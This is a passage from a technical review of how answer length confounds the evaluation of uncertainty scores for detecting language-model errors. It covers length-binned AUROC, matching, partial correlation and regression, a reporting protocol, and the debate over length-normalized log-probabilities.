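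This suggests that the penalty for extra words causes most of the reordering in their study. The comparison is imperfect because the recall label uses a cut-off of 1.0 instead of 0.3 and gives credit for lists of candidate answers. It also applies only to one-sentence answers. *The Illusion of Progress* reports no AUROCs under recall, so its results can't be split the same way.

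## When a long answer is real evidence of error

Long answers can be wrong more often than short ones even when every answer is labeled correctly. Models may give longer answers to hard questions, a model may write more once it has made an error, and an answer with more claims has more chances to contain a false one. Length plays a different causal role in each case, so controlling for it discards different information about error.

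### Proxy, consequence or cause

When a hard question leads to both a long answer and an error, length is a proxy for difficulty. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) finds that responses get longer as difficulty rises on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty. The proxy is loose, however, as *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) notes that models trained to reason at length sometimes generate thousands of unnecessary tokens on easy problems. Comparing only answers of similar length discards some information about difficulty that would help a system decide which answers to hold back.

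Length can also be a consequence of error. *ShorterBetter* (2025) took 150 mathematics problems, collected ten responses to each from two small reasoning models, and kept the problems that had both right and wrong responses. The wrong responses were longer than the right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. Each comparison is between responses to the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain the gap.

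A token limit could partly explain why incorrect responses are longer, because a response that runs out of tokens is long and usually has no final answer. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) excludes unfinished responses from its analysis by difficulty and still finds that correct answers are typically shorter on both easy and hard questions.

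*The Illusion of Progress* suggests that errors might lengthen an answer because the model adds context to keep a false answer coherent, or because an early mistake leads to others, but it doesn't test either idea. The same-problem comparisons would also fit if length caused the errors, since a longer chain of reasoning has more steps that may go wrong. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between chain length and performance as mainly correlational, although some researchers have changed the length budget directly.

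If errors lengthen answers, controlling for length discards evidence of error. It can also distort the evaluation of other scores. Suppose errors and hedging both make answers longer. A long answer with little hedging must then be long for some other reason, often an error. Among long answers, hedging would therefore look like a sign of correctness, even if hedged answers are wrong more often overall.

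Length comes closest to causing error when every extra claim could be false. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 2 claims contains an error 10% of the time and one with 20 claims 64% of the time. Controlling for length removes most of this difference and leaves a measure of how reliable the individual claims are. That is useful for comparing how accurately two models state facts, but a reader who needs a whole report to be right cares about the chance that it contains any error.

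For that reader, adding over the answer is the right calculation. A claim with a 95% chance of being right contributes 0.051 to a summed negative log-probability, so 20 claims contribute 1.03, which corresponds to a 36% chance that all of them are right. An average would rate the 2-claim and 20-claim answers as equally reliable. (Real token probabilities also reflect wording, so the summed score only approximates this.)

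The number of claims matters only if the correctness label covers all of them, which a comparison with a one-word reference doesn't.

The risk per claim isn't fixed either. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested a prompt that specified the length and structure of answers to LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual responses. One instruction-tuned model's hallucination rate fell from 83.6% under the original prompt to 12.3%, and another's fell from 72.8% to 14.8%. The rate for a base model that didn't follow the instruction barely changed, from 92.9% to 90.4%. The new prompt may have changed which facts the models chose to state, so these drops can't be attributed to length alone. But they show that asking for a long answer doesn't necessarily produce more errors.

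### Two studies disagree about short answers

Santilli and colleagues found that length-only baselines ranked last when a judge labeled the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* also used a judge, but found that length did almost as well as some of the established scores. The table gives that paper's mean AUROCs over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA for prompts with five example answers.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
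|---|---|---|
| Length of the graded answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the sampled lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. The second and third rows use ten extra samples per question, and when the lengths vary widely, the samples differ from one another. The standard deviation therefore partly measures disagreement between answers. The baselines of Santilli and colleagues count only the tokens or characters of the graded answer, so the fair comparison is with the first row of the table.

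The answer format is a more likely explanation for the rest. Santilli's group asked for one full sentence, whose length depends a lot on how much of the question it repeats. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for answers as brief as possible and gave examples of one or two words. When the expected answer is a bare name, a long answer usually means that the model has explained, hedged or refused.

Refusals account for much of the signal on Llama. With example answers in the prompt, its 692 refusals on NQ-Open make up about 27% of the answers marked wrong. If every refusal were longer than every correct answer, and length were otherwise uninformative, the length-only AUROC would be 0.64, compared with the reported 0.686. Mistral refused only 117 times. The same calculation gives it an AUROC of 0.53, compared with the reported 0.664, so most of its signal must come from something else.

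Differences between the models explain less. Both groups tested Mistral models of about seven billion parameters, and three of their question sets overlap. But Santilli's group averaged over four models, which could hide a link between length and error in one of them. They also gave the models the background passage for SQuAD, while the other study didn't.

The judges differed too. If GPT-4o mini tended to reject long correct answers, that would raise the length-only AUROC in *The Illusion of Progress*. To settle this, researchers would need to run both prompts on the same models with the same judge and report refusals separately.

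### When a dataset mixes tasks

Longer responses can contain more claims, but a dataset may also combine tasks that differ in both length and error rate. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* studied responses from RAGTruth, which includes summaries, answers based on a passage, and texts written from structured data. Human annotators marked the unsupported parts of each response, and a response counts as hallucinated if any part was marked.

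For Llama-2-13B, the hallucination rate rises from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest. Token count predicts hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty score in the study on that model. But when responses are compared only with others in the same fifth, its mean AUROC is only 0.54 to 0.57.

Responses within each fifth have similar lengths, so the low AUROC values there are compatible with a real overall link between length and hallucination. If the hallucination rate rose in equal steps from one fifth to the next, the differences between fifths would give an AUROC of about 0.74 on their own. If the rate also rose steadily inside each fifth, the AUROC there would average about 0.56. The published figures are close to both values, so they fit a risk that grows smoothly with length. They don't show whether the growth comes from extra claims or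 from the mix of tasks.

The mix of tasks matters most in *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), a chest X-ray benchmark that tested six vision-language models on 856 images. For each image, the models described all the findings, answered a yes-or-no question about one finding, and proposed a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain the image). A keyword rule marked a response as hallucinated if it reported an absent finding or missed a present one. Response length predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.782 over all 15,408 responses, and 0.908 for one model.

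The prompts differ greatly in both length and error rate. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Prompt | Mean length in characters | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 187 | 20.8% |
| Description of all findings | 1,229 | 95.7% |
| Differential diagnosis | 1,834 | 97.2% |

Ranking Gemini's responses by prompt alone, in the table's order, would give an AUROC of about 0.91, compared with 0.898 for length. Length would therefore tell little more to someone who already knows which question the model received. The high rate for differential diagnoses may also be partly an artefact, because a keyword rule can count a reasonable suggestion as a false finding.

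Wang and Li checked for confounding by calculating AUROC separately for each prompt, and got 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions. But the figure for differential diagnoses reflects a difference between models. BiomedCLIP, which selects labels instead of writing text, averages 128 characters on this prompt, while the other five models average at least 1,399. It supplies about two thirds of the responses without a hallucination. If its outputs were always the shortest and length were otherwise uninformative, the AUROC would still be about 0.77.

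They also report AUROCs of 0.765 to 0.798 among images with similar numbers of findings, so image complexity probably doesn't explain the overall result. But each of these groups mixes the three prompts, so differences between prompts could still explain it.

### Trace length in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long working text, called a trace, before their final answer. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the length of this trace predicts errors. The experiments used four models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, all fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 models, on ten datasets of mostly short-answer and multiple-choice questions.

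On average, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.02 or 0.03 of that of verbalized confidence, the confidence a model states when asked. The two signals only partly overlap. For the 32-billion-parameter models, a standardized sum of the two did best in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

Length was a much weaker signal in the original Qwen models, so Devic and colleagues attribute the signal to reasoning training. They report that it remains after adjusting for problem difficulty and for a length bias that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, can introduce. Two of their 32-billion-parameter models were trained from the Qwen model by supervised fine-tuning alone, so GRPO can't have created the effect in them directly, although the traces they were trained on may already have contained it.

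*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, from September 2026, disputes that reasoning training is necessary. It tested eight models on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem graded by exact match. On MATH-500, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929, with a mean of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. The highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. The preregistered prediction was the opposite, that length would be a stronger signal with reasoning.

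Two of the four models without reasoning are Qwen3 models with the reasoning mode switched off. They have the same weights as the reasoning versions, so they had the same training. Their results show that length can predict errors even when a model doesn't write a reasoning trace, but not whether the training matters. The evidence about training comes from the two Gemma models.

The paper attributes the disagreement to answer format. Length varies little on the questions that Devic and colleagues used, but on open-ended mathematics it varies widely with difficulty. This explains the higher AUROCs on MATH-500, but not why reasoning training strengthened the signal in the earlier study, which used the same datasets before and after training. The two findings could both hold if training makes length more informative on tasks that otherwise get uniformly short answers, while almost any model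 gives long answers to mathematics problems.

Devic and colleagues trace the signal to "forking" tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's next-token distribution tends to have high entropy. Counting these tokens works about as well as counting all tokens. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* instead treats the number of hedging words as a proxy for length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging expressions has an AUROC of 0.807, which falls to 0.474 once the linear effect of length is removed.

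Adjusting for length can't show whether doubt lengthens a trace or long traces simply contain more words of every kind, including hedges. In the first case, where a "wait" often starts another stretch of reasoning, removing the effect of length also removes the effect of doubt. In the second, the count of hedging words adds no information beyond length. Researchers could test the two explanations by suppressing hedging tokens such as "wait" during generation and measuring whether length still predicts errors.

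### Why length transfers badly

For all eight models, length had a lower AUROC on the other four benchmarks in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220. Two of those benchmarks are multiple-choice, and guessing limits the AUROC of any score on them. Gemma-3-12B answers 38.6% of the four-option GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. If it either knows an answer or guesses at random, more than half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. No score based on its output can separate these from unlucky guesses, so the highest possible AUROC is about 0.735.

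Guessing doesn't explain the whole loss, because length's score also fell further than those of the other signals. Its drop was the largest in six of the eight models and nearly tied for the largest in the other two. Sequence log-probability became more informative on the other benchmarks in six models. Changing the benchmark doesn't always weaken length, though, since it scored 0.965 on AMC, another set of open-ended mathematics problems.

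A cut-off in tokens transfers even less well than a ranking, because models differ in how much they normally write. On MATH-500, Gemma-3-27B averages 771 tokens per problem and Olmo-3-Think-7B averages 6,105, so a 3,000-token response is unusually long for Gemma but short for Olmo. *U-Space* reports that the median trace is 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones on four benchmarks, but the two distributions overlap heavily. On TriviaQA, differences between models produce a second peak in the distribution of lengths. Later training can also make a cut-off obsolete, since it can change how long responses are. For example, the methods in *Correct, Concise and Complete* shortened both right and wrong responses.

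The link between length and error can even reverse, so that longer reasoning is more accurate. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to rise with reasoning length and then fall, so a very short trace may also be a warning sign. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) finds slightly better results with longer traces for most models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an F1 score of 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest. The correlations were weak, below 0.2, and significant for only two models. One possible reason longer traces did better is that the task rewards finding many relationships, so stopping early lowers the score.

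Length is therefore most useful as a sign of error when one model answers one kind of question under a fixed prompt and its answers are free to vary in length. Open-ended mathematics with exact-match grading fits these conditions best. In other settings, a user first needs a sample of reliably labelled answers from the same model and prompt to check whether longer answers are more or less likely to be wrong, and to choose a cut-off. The user has to repeat this check if the model, prompt or mix of questions changes, because the same token count can then correspond to a different risk of error.

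## Evaluation designs that hold length fixed

Researchers can test what an uncertainty score adds beyond length by comparing answers of the same length, adjusting for length statistically, or lengthening an answer and checking how the score changes.

### Two lengths by hand

Suppose a model gives 200 answers of only two lengths, and careful people label them.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 20 |
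| Long | 20 | 80 |

The answers form 10,000 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Ranking by length alone orders 6,400 pairs correctly (short right, long wrong) and 400 incorrectly (long right, short wrong). The remaining 3,200 pairs are ties and count half, so the length-only AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000 = 0.80.

Among the short answers alone, length can't separate right from wrong, and the same goes for the long ones. Its AUROC is 0.50 in both groups. But the two groups contain only 3,200 of the 10,000 pairs, so an evaluation within groups no longer compares the other 68%. For any score,

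AUROC = 0.32 × (AUROC over equal-length pairs) + 0.68 × (AUROC over unequal-length pairs)

Length alone scores 0.50 on the part of the AUROC that holds length fixed and 0.94 on the part that doesn't. A length-controlled AUROC reports only the first part, even though the second makes up most of the ordinary AUROC here.

### AUROC within length bins

The usual way to hold length fixed is to sort answers by length, divide them into bins, compute AUROC in each bin and average the results. This requires only the length, score and label of each answer. *U-Space* measures length as the total number of generated tokens, including reasoning. It uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers and forms them separately for each model, dataset and random seed, so no bin mixes answers from a model that writes long reasoning with answers from one that writes short reasoning.

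The average can weight each bin by its size or by its number of right-wrong pairs:

size-weighted = Σ nₖAₖ / Σ nₖ

pair-weighted = Σ rₖwₖAₖ / Σ rₖwₖ

Here Aₖ is the AUROC in bin k, which has nₖ answers, rₖ of them right and wₖ wrong. In the two-length example the weightings agree, because each group has 100 answers and 1,600 pairs. They diverge when errors are rare in one bin. Suppose 98 of 100 short answers and 50 of 100 long answers are right, and a score has an AUROC of 0.90 among the short answers and 0.60 among the long ones. The size-weighted average is then 0.75, and the pair-weighted average is 0.62.

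The 0.90 is computed from two wrong answers. If one of them moved from the highest score in its bin to the lowest, the size-weighted average would drop by 0.25 and the pair-weighted average by only 0.04. Pair weighting also keeps the usual meaning of AUROC, since it gives the probability that a random right-wrong pair from the same bin is ranked correctly. Size weighting, which *U-Space* uses, makes sense if the score has to work equally well at every length, but it needs enough errors in every bin.

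*U-Space* also computes PR-AUC within bins, but these values aren't comparable with ordinary PR-AUC. For P(True) on Gemma 4, binning barely changes AUROC (0.531 to 0.532) but raises PR-AUC from 0.225 to 0.250. Small bins can explain the rise. If 21% of answers are wrong and the order is random, the expected average precision, a common way to compute PR-AUC, is about 0.215 for 1,000 answers and 0.243 for 100. The expected AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

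### Wide bins and narrow bins

Answers within a bin still vary in length. If the risk of error rises evenly from the shortest answer to the longest, splitting the answers into K equal bins leaves a predictor that uses only length with roughly 1/K of its original margin over 0.5. In *U-Space*, that predictor's score falls from 0.686 to 0.524 with ten bins, which leaves 13% of the margin.

Four bins leave much more of the length effect. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an uncertainty score for systems in which several language-model agents discuss a question over several rounds. The researchers tested it in 20 combinations of model, system and dataset, with 200 questions in each, and divided the questions into length quartiles. Within quartiles, the AUROC of length alone fell from 0.663 to 0.560. It kept 37% of its margin over 0.5, more than the quarter the rule predicts, so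 the risk probably didn't rise evenly with length. The summed score had an average AUROC of 0.584 within the same quartiles, only 0.024 above length alone.

More bins would remove more of the length effect, but each bin would contain fewer errors, which makes its AUROC noisier. Gemma 4 answers 89% of the MMLU-Pro questions in *U-Space* correctly, so ten bins of 100 answers have 11 errors each on average. With 11 errors in a bin, the AUROC of a score unrelated to correctness has a standard deviation of about 0.09. With two errors, the standard deviation is 0.21. A bin with no errors has no AUROC and has to be left out. Averaging over bins, benchmarks and seeds reduces this noise, but the length-only baseline on Gemma 4 still had a standard deviation of 0.026 over the three seeds.

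Two hundred questions leave little room for more than four length groups. In one of the systems that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-4o mini got 70% of MMLU-Pro questions right. At that accuracy, 200 questions would produce 60 wrong answers, an average of 15 per group with four length groups and six per group with ten.

An evaluation can also hold length fixed without bins by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%, and counting how often the wrong answer has the higher score. This avoids separating two answers of nearly equal length that fall on either side of a bin edge, and it weights by pairs automatically. An answer can appear in many pairs, so confidence intervals have to come from resampling questions rather than pairs.

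### Matching right and wrong answers

Matching uses the same bins. In each bin, the evaluator randomly discards answers from the larger class until there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The evaluator then computes a single AUROC over the remaining answers from all bins. In the two-length example, matching discards 120 answers and leaves 20 right and 20 wrong answers of each length.

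The next table compares three scores. The first is length alone. The second ranks short answers ahead of long ones, and right answers ahead of wrong ones within each length. The third ignores length and ranks a right answer ahead of a wrong one with probability 0.70.

| Score | All answers | Within lengths | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Length first, then errors | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
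| Ignores length | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Length alone performs at chance under both controls, but the second score's results differ. The matched set still contains pairs of a long right answer and a short wrong one, and the score ranks all of these pairs incorrectly. Comparing only answers of the same length excludes these pairs, which hides the weakness. Matching is therefore the better test for someone who will apply one cut-off to the raw score at all lengths, while the within-length figure suits someone who plans to correct the score for length first.

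Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, matched answers by length in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from passages found by a search. They used four models and two question sets. For each of the eight combinations, they grouped answers into bins by word count and, within each bin, matched answers supported by the passages with answers containing an unsupported claim. This left between 746 and 2,208 answers per combination.

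They then checked the control by using length alone to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Its AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.530 in the eight combinations, so the matching worked. The highest value comes from the smallest set, where the standard error would be about 0.02 if half the answers were unsupported. All eight values are at or above 0.5, which could be due to small length differences left inside the bins or to the method, since fitting a classifier to length selects whichever direction works better. The paper doesn't give the length-only AUROC before matching, so the size of the confound that matching removed is unknown.

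Matching also changes the share of wrong answers, which affects every metric that depends on it. Ansari and Agrahari report that each combination has a cut-off at which at least 95% of flagged answers are unsupported. At that precision, perplexity has a median recall of 0.366. If half the matched answers are unsupported, perplexity also flags about 2% of the supported ones. In a system where only 10% of answers are unsupported, the same detection rates would give a precision of about 68%.

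### Partial correlation and regression

A partial correlation uses every answer. It removes the straight-line effect of length from both the score and the label, and correlates what remains. With u for the score, w for being wrong and L for length,

r(u,w | L) = [r(u,w) − r(u,L) · r(w,L)] / √[(1 − r(u,L)²)(1 − r(w,L)²)]

*The First Token Knows* applies this formula but holds correctness fixed instead of length. With this control, the correlation between first-token confidence and length for Qwen2.5 7B went from −0.14 to −0.04 on PopQA and from −0.11 to −0.05 on TriviaQA. This shows that the score depends little on length among equally correct answers. Measuring how well the score detects errors among equally long answers requires holding length fixed instead.

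A straight-line adjustment fails when the trend with length is curved. Suppose a model gives 100 short, 100 medium and 100 long answers, with the three lengths evenly spaced, and 80, 20 and 80 of them are wrong, respectively. A score that equals 1 for short and long answers and 0 for medium ones depends only on length. But neither the score nor the errors have a straight-line relation to length, so the adjustment removes nothing and leaves a partial correlation of 0.58. Comparing answers within each length correctly gives an AUROC of 0.50. Reasoning models can plausibly show such a curve, since their accuracy can first rise and then fall as their traces get longer.

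The same example shows that the length-only check can miss a strong relationship between length and errors. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.50 over all 300 answers, but a plot of the error rate against length would reveal the relationship.

Logistic regression can measure how much an uncertainty score improves error prediction beyond length alone. One fits a model that predicts errors from length, then adds the score and measures the gain in AUROC. Both AUROCs should come from held-out answers, because an extra variable almost always improves the fit to the training data. Length can enter the model as bins or a flexible curve to handle curved trends.

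The gains tend to look small because length alone already ranks most unequal-length pairs correctly, so the score can add little to those. In the two-length example, the score that ignores length has an AUROC of 0.70 within each length. Adding it to length raises the AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.86 if its values are normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers.

Li and colleagues report average gains of 0.018 for the summed score, significant in 5 of 20 settings, and 0.056 for their own score, significant in 14. Their score averages the summed scores of all the agents' responses over all rounds, so the length of the final response doesn't fully account for the length that affects it. They therefore ran a second regression that already included the ordinary summed score, the length of the final response and the length of the whole discussion, and their score still added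 0.04. Evaluations of reasoning models need the same care, because a summed score may cover the whole trace while an overlap label is based only on the final answer.

A regression also learns from the labels whether a high score indicates a correct or an incorrect answer. In one of Li and colleagues' settings, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.36 on the arithmetic problems of GSM-Hard, which means it ranked incorrect answers as more certain than correct ones more often than not. A regression would reverse the score and make it look useful, but someone without labels would use it in the normal direction and do worse than chance.

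### Building answers of equal length

Researchers can also build a dataset in which right and wrong answers have similar lengths. *U-Space* reports that Heo and colleagues (2025) found systematic length differences between the right and wrong responses that models naturally produce, and introduced a length-neutral benchmark to address them.

Ansari and Agrahari both constructed answers and matched them by length. They prompted a model to make one local change to an answer, such as a different name, date or number, and keep its short style. They kept the altered answer only if a judge model found it unsupported by the passages. Editing makes length matches easier to find, because an answer with one date replaced is about as long as the original.

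Editing errors into answers while keeping their length fixed makes comparisons cleaner, but the edited errors differ from a model's own. A model tends to write what it finds probable, so replacing a word in its answer will usually lower the probability of the text. Perplexity may then detect the edit rather than the model's uncertainty. In the study, perplexity reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91 on the edited answers but averaged only 0.584 on question-answering responses from RAGTruth. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the editing may not explain the whole gap.

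Changing the prompt is a milder way to control length by construction. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores for vision-language models can separate problematic inputs, such as blurred photos, from clean ones. Its AUROCs therefore compare kinds of input, not right and wrong answers. On Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone separated bad images from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. An instruction to answer briefly removed that length advantage. On four models, it also reduced the share of refusals on bad images from between 27% and 71% to between 11% and 43%, and the best score for detecting mismatches between image and question fell by 0.06 to 0.07. Because a new prompt produces new answers, any change in AUROC can't be attributed to length alone.

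A limit on output tokens is an even cruder way to hold length fixed. Wang and colleagues capped answers at 20 tokens, which truncated 84% to 97% of the main answers from five of their models. Scores computed on the truncated text don't reflect what the model would have written next. Two answers can also count as equally long even though one was nearly finished and the other had hardly begun.

### Lengthening a fixed answer

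The designs so far compare different answers, which may differ in more than length. An intervention changes the length of one answer or trace and keeps the rest the same. For example, the padding experiment in *U-Space* inserted counting sequences before a fixed answer. *U-Space* standardized each score within each question and calculated its Spearman correlation with the number of inserted tokens.

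The procedure needs no correctness labels, because the answer never changes. It can show that extra tokens by themselves change a score, which none of the comparisons above can do. But it doesn't measure how well the score detects errors. A score might change a lot over 20,000 tokens of counting and still rank ordinary traces well, if their lengths vary much less.

This design also works only for scores computed from a fixed text. *U-Space* left out semantic entropy and SentenceSAR because they need newly sampled answers, which might differ from the fixed one. The questions were also so easy that most sets of samples had a single meaning, which would have left little entropy to measure. *U-Space* omitted P(True) as well, since it would have needed a separate pass over every padded text. The results come from one model and 24 questions, which is enough to show how summing and averaging behave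 but not to estimate the size of the effect on a typical benchmark.

The same approach can test the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* lengthened answers through repetition but reported only the resulting AUROC. A more informative experiment would add words that leave the claim unchanged and record each answer's uncertainty score and correctness label separately. If the score rises and correct answers get labeled incorrect, the experiment has directly produced shared length bias. If only the score or only the label changes, length affects just that part of the evaluation.

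### Real signal and broken labels

In the two-length example, the labels are accurate, so long answers really are more likely to be wrong. A system that withheld every long answer would cut its error rate from 50% to 20%. The controlled AUROC of 0.50 doesn't reflect this benefit because it compares only answers of the same length, and length cannot distinguish between those.

Refusals are another case where controlling for length can remove useful information. In *VLM-UQBench*, 71% of Gemma 4 12B's answers to bad images were refusals, compared with 3% for clean inputs. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best score based on several samples had an AUROC of 0.67 for bad images. The control also removed the difference between refusing and answering, even though a refusal is good evidence that the photo was unusable. Reporting refusals separately would show how much of the length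 effect comes from them.

A faulty labelling rule is a more serious problem, because the length-only check can't detect it. Suppose the labels in the two-length table came from an overlap rule, and 80 of the 100 long answers were actually right. The rule accepts 20 of those 80, rejects the other 60 for their extra words, and correctly rejects the 20 wrong answers. The table is unchanged, so length alone still scores 0.80 overall and 0.50 within each length, and the control seems to have worked.

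Labeling errors would still lower the measured AUROC of a perfect error detector. The detector gives all the correct long answers the same low score, including the 60 that the rule rejected, so its measured AUROC among long answers is (20 + 30)/80 = 0.625. Averaging this with 1.00 for the short answers gives 0.81, whereas accurate labels would give 1.00.

If the grading rule marks every long answer wrong, the long group has no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. Within-bin AUROC then describes only the short answers, and matching right and wrong answers by length discards every long one. In a regression, length predicts error so well that the uncertainty score adds little. None of these designs can recover which long answers were actually right, because the labels don't distinguish them.

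ROUGE-L F1 can label equally long correct answers differently, because the length at which a correct answer fails depends on the length of the reference. At a cut-off of 0.3, a 12-word answer that contains the whole reference passes if the reference has three words but fails if it has two. An uncertainty score that happens to be higher on questions with very short references would therefore look better than it is, even within a single length bin.

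### A reporting protocol

An evaluation can guard against these failures in the following order. The labels come first because none of the later steps can correct them.

1. Have people grade a sample that includes plenty of short and long answers, and report how often the automatic label wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts answers in each length group. If the label fails on long answers, replace it before going further.

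2. Define length. State whether it covers the final answer, the reasoning trace or both, and use the length that enters the score and the label. Count refusals, and count the answers left out because they were cut off or had no readable result. *U-Space* excluded such answers, and on average could score 926 of Qwen3.5's 1,000 responses to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Cut-off responses are the longest of all, so leaving them out can weaken the link between length and error before any control is applied.

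3. Give the ordinary AUROC of every method and of length alone, separately for each model, prompt and dataset. Add a plot or table of error rates by length, so that a curved trend is visible.

4. Give AUROC within length bins, with the number of right and wrong answers in each bin. Weight by pairs unless there is a reason to treat all lengths equally, and repeat the calculation with twice as many bins if there are enough errors.

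5. Put length alone through the same control. If its AUROC stays clearly above 0.5, use narrower bins, or compare each method with that value instead of with 0.5.

6. Add the test that fits the intended use. For a raw score with one cut-off, that is AUROC on a matched set. For a score that will be combined with length, it is the gain over a flexible regression on length, measured on held-out answers.

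7. Calculate confidence intervals for the differences between methods by resampling questions, and keep all answers to a question together. Redo the binning or matching in every resample, since the choice of bins and discarded answers adds uncertainty of its own.

8. To claim that length itself moves a score, lengthen fixed answers or traces and report the change. A correlation across different answers isn't enough for that claim.

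## Removing length from the score itself

The controls described so far change the evaluation. Researchers can also change the uncertainty score itself so that it depends less on length. The oldest method is to divide the score by the number of tokens, but researchers disagree about whether this is justified.

### The case for averaging

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, argued for averaging in translation and speech recognition because a model's distribution over long outputs can have higher entropy than its distribution over short ones. To compare outputs of different lengths, they used the *rate* of each uncertainty measure, the measure divided by the number of tokens.

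They tested this on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models. One of their comparisons is between the summed score of the top output and the same score divided by length. These are the PRRs:

| Test set | Summed score | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, LibriSpeech "clean" | 0.563 | 0.685 |
| Speech, LibriSpeech "other" | 0.544 | 0.760 |
| Speech, AMI meetings | 0.266 | 0.668 |
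| Translation, news | 0.307 | 0.466 |
| Translation, medical | 0.336 | 0.455 |

Dividing the uncertainty score by length helps on every test set, but the way researchers grade these tasks may be part of the reason. They usually grade speech recognition by word error rate, which is an average over words. A 40-word transcript with two errors has the same error rate as a 20-word transcript with one. An averaged uncertainty score suits word error rate better than it suits question answering, where one mistake can make the whole answer wrong.

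Malinin and Gales also used the scores to detect unfamiliar inputs. Dividing the summed score, weighted over several outputs, by length raised the AUROC on five of seven test sets, for example from 0.90 to 0.98 on the AMI meetings. But it lowered the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.22 when they gave French sentences to an English–German system, which tends to copy the foreign words into its output. They suggest that a long sentence is more likely to contain a word the system fails to copy, and that averaging hides the resulting jump in uncertainty. The AUROC also fell slightly on German inputs, from 0.37 to 0.35, although they call the French inputs the only exception to the benefit of averaging.

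### The case for the whole-answer probability

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, defend the unnormalized score. They start from proper scoring rules, which penalize a probabilistic prediction so that the true probabilities have the lowest expected penalty. Each rule leads to an uncertainty measure, namely the penalty a model should expect if outcomes follow its own predictions. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative log-probability of the outcome, so the expected penalty is the entropy, which has to be estimated from many samples. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the outcome is the model's most likely output, y*, and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is then

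1 − P(y*)

This quantity ranks answers in the same order as −log P(y*), the summed score of the most likely answer. Finding y* exactly would take too long, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer instead and call the result G-NLL.

This derivation doesn't call for dividing the log-probability by length. *MARS* (2024) points out that dividing also produces values that aren't a probability distribution. Suppose a model writes two tokens and has two equally likely options for each. The four possible outputs each have a probability of 0.25, but their length-normalized values are 0.5 each and add up to 2.

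However, 1 − P(y*) measures uncertainty about the exact wording, because it is the chance that a new sample would differ from y* in at least one token. A full sentence usually has many paraphrases, so this chance can be high even when almost every sample would state the same fact. The theory therefore explains why a measure of uncertainty about wording should rise with length, but not why a longer answer should be more likely to be wrong. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that G-NLL ignores meaning and leave a version based on the most likely meaning group to future work.

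In their experiments, G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer format and label. The table averages their results over six models and three question sets. Discrete semantic entropy uses only the share of samples in each meaning group, not token probabilities.

| Answers and label | Monte Carlo entropy | Normalized Monte Carlo entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | G-NLL |
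|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, SQuAD F1 above 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.799 | 0.807 | 0.826 |
| Short phrases, judge | 0.691 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| Full sentences, judge | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.606 | 0.617 |

The first two rows use the same kind of answers with different labels. When the judge replaces F1, G-NLL's lead over discrete semantic entropy shrinks from 0.019 to 0.011. Some of the lead under F1 may therefore come from shared length bias.

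Normalizing Monte Carlo entropy improved it on short phrases and made no difference on full sentences, so these results don't show that normalization is harmful. The main comparison also leaves out the perplexity of the greedy answer, which would have isolated the effect of dividing by length.

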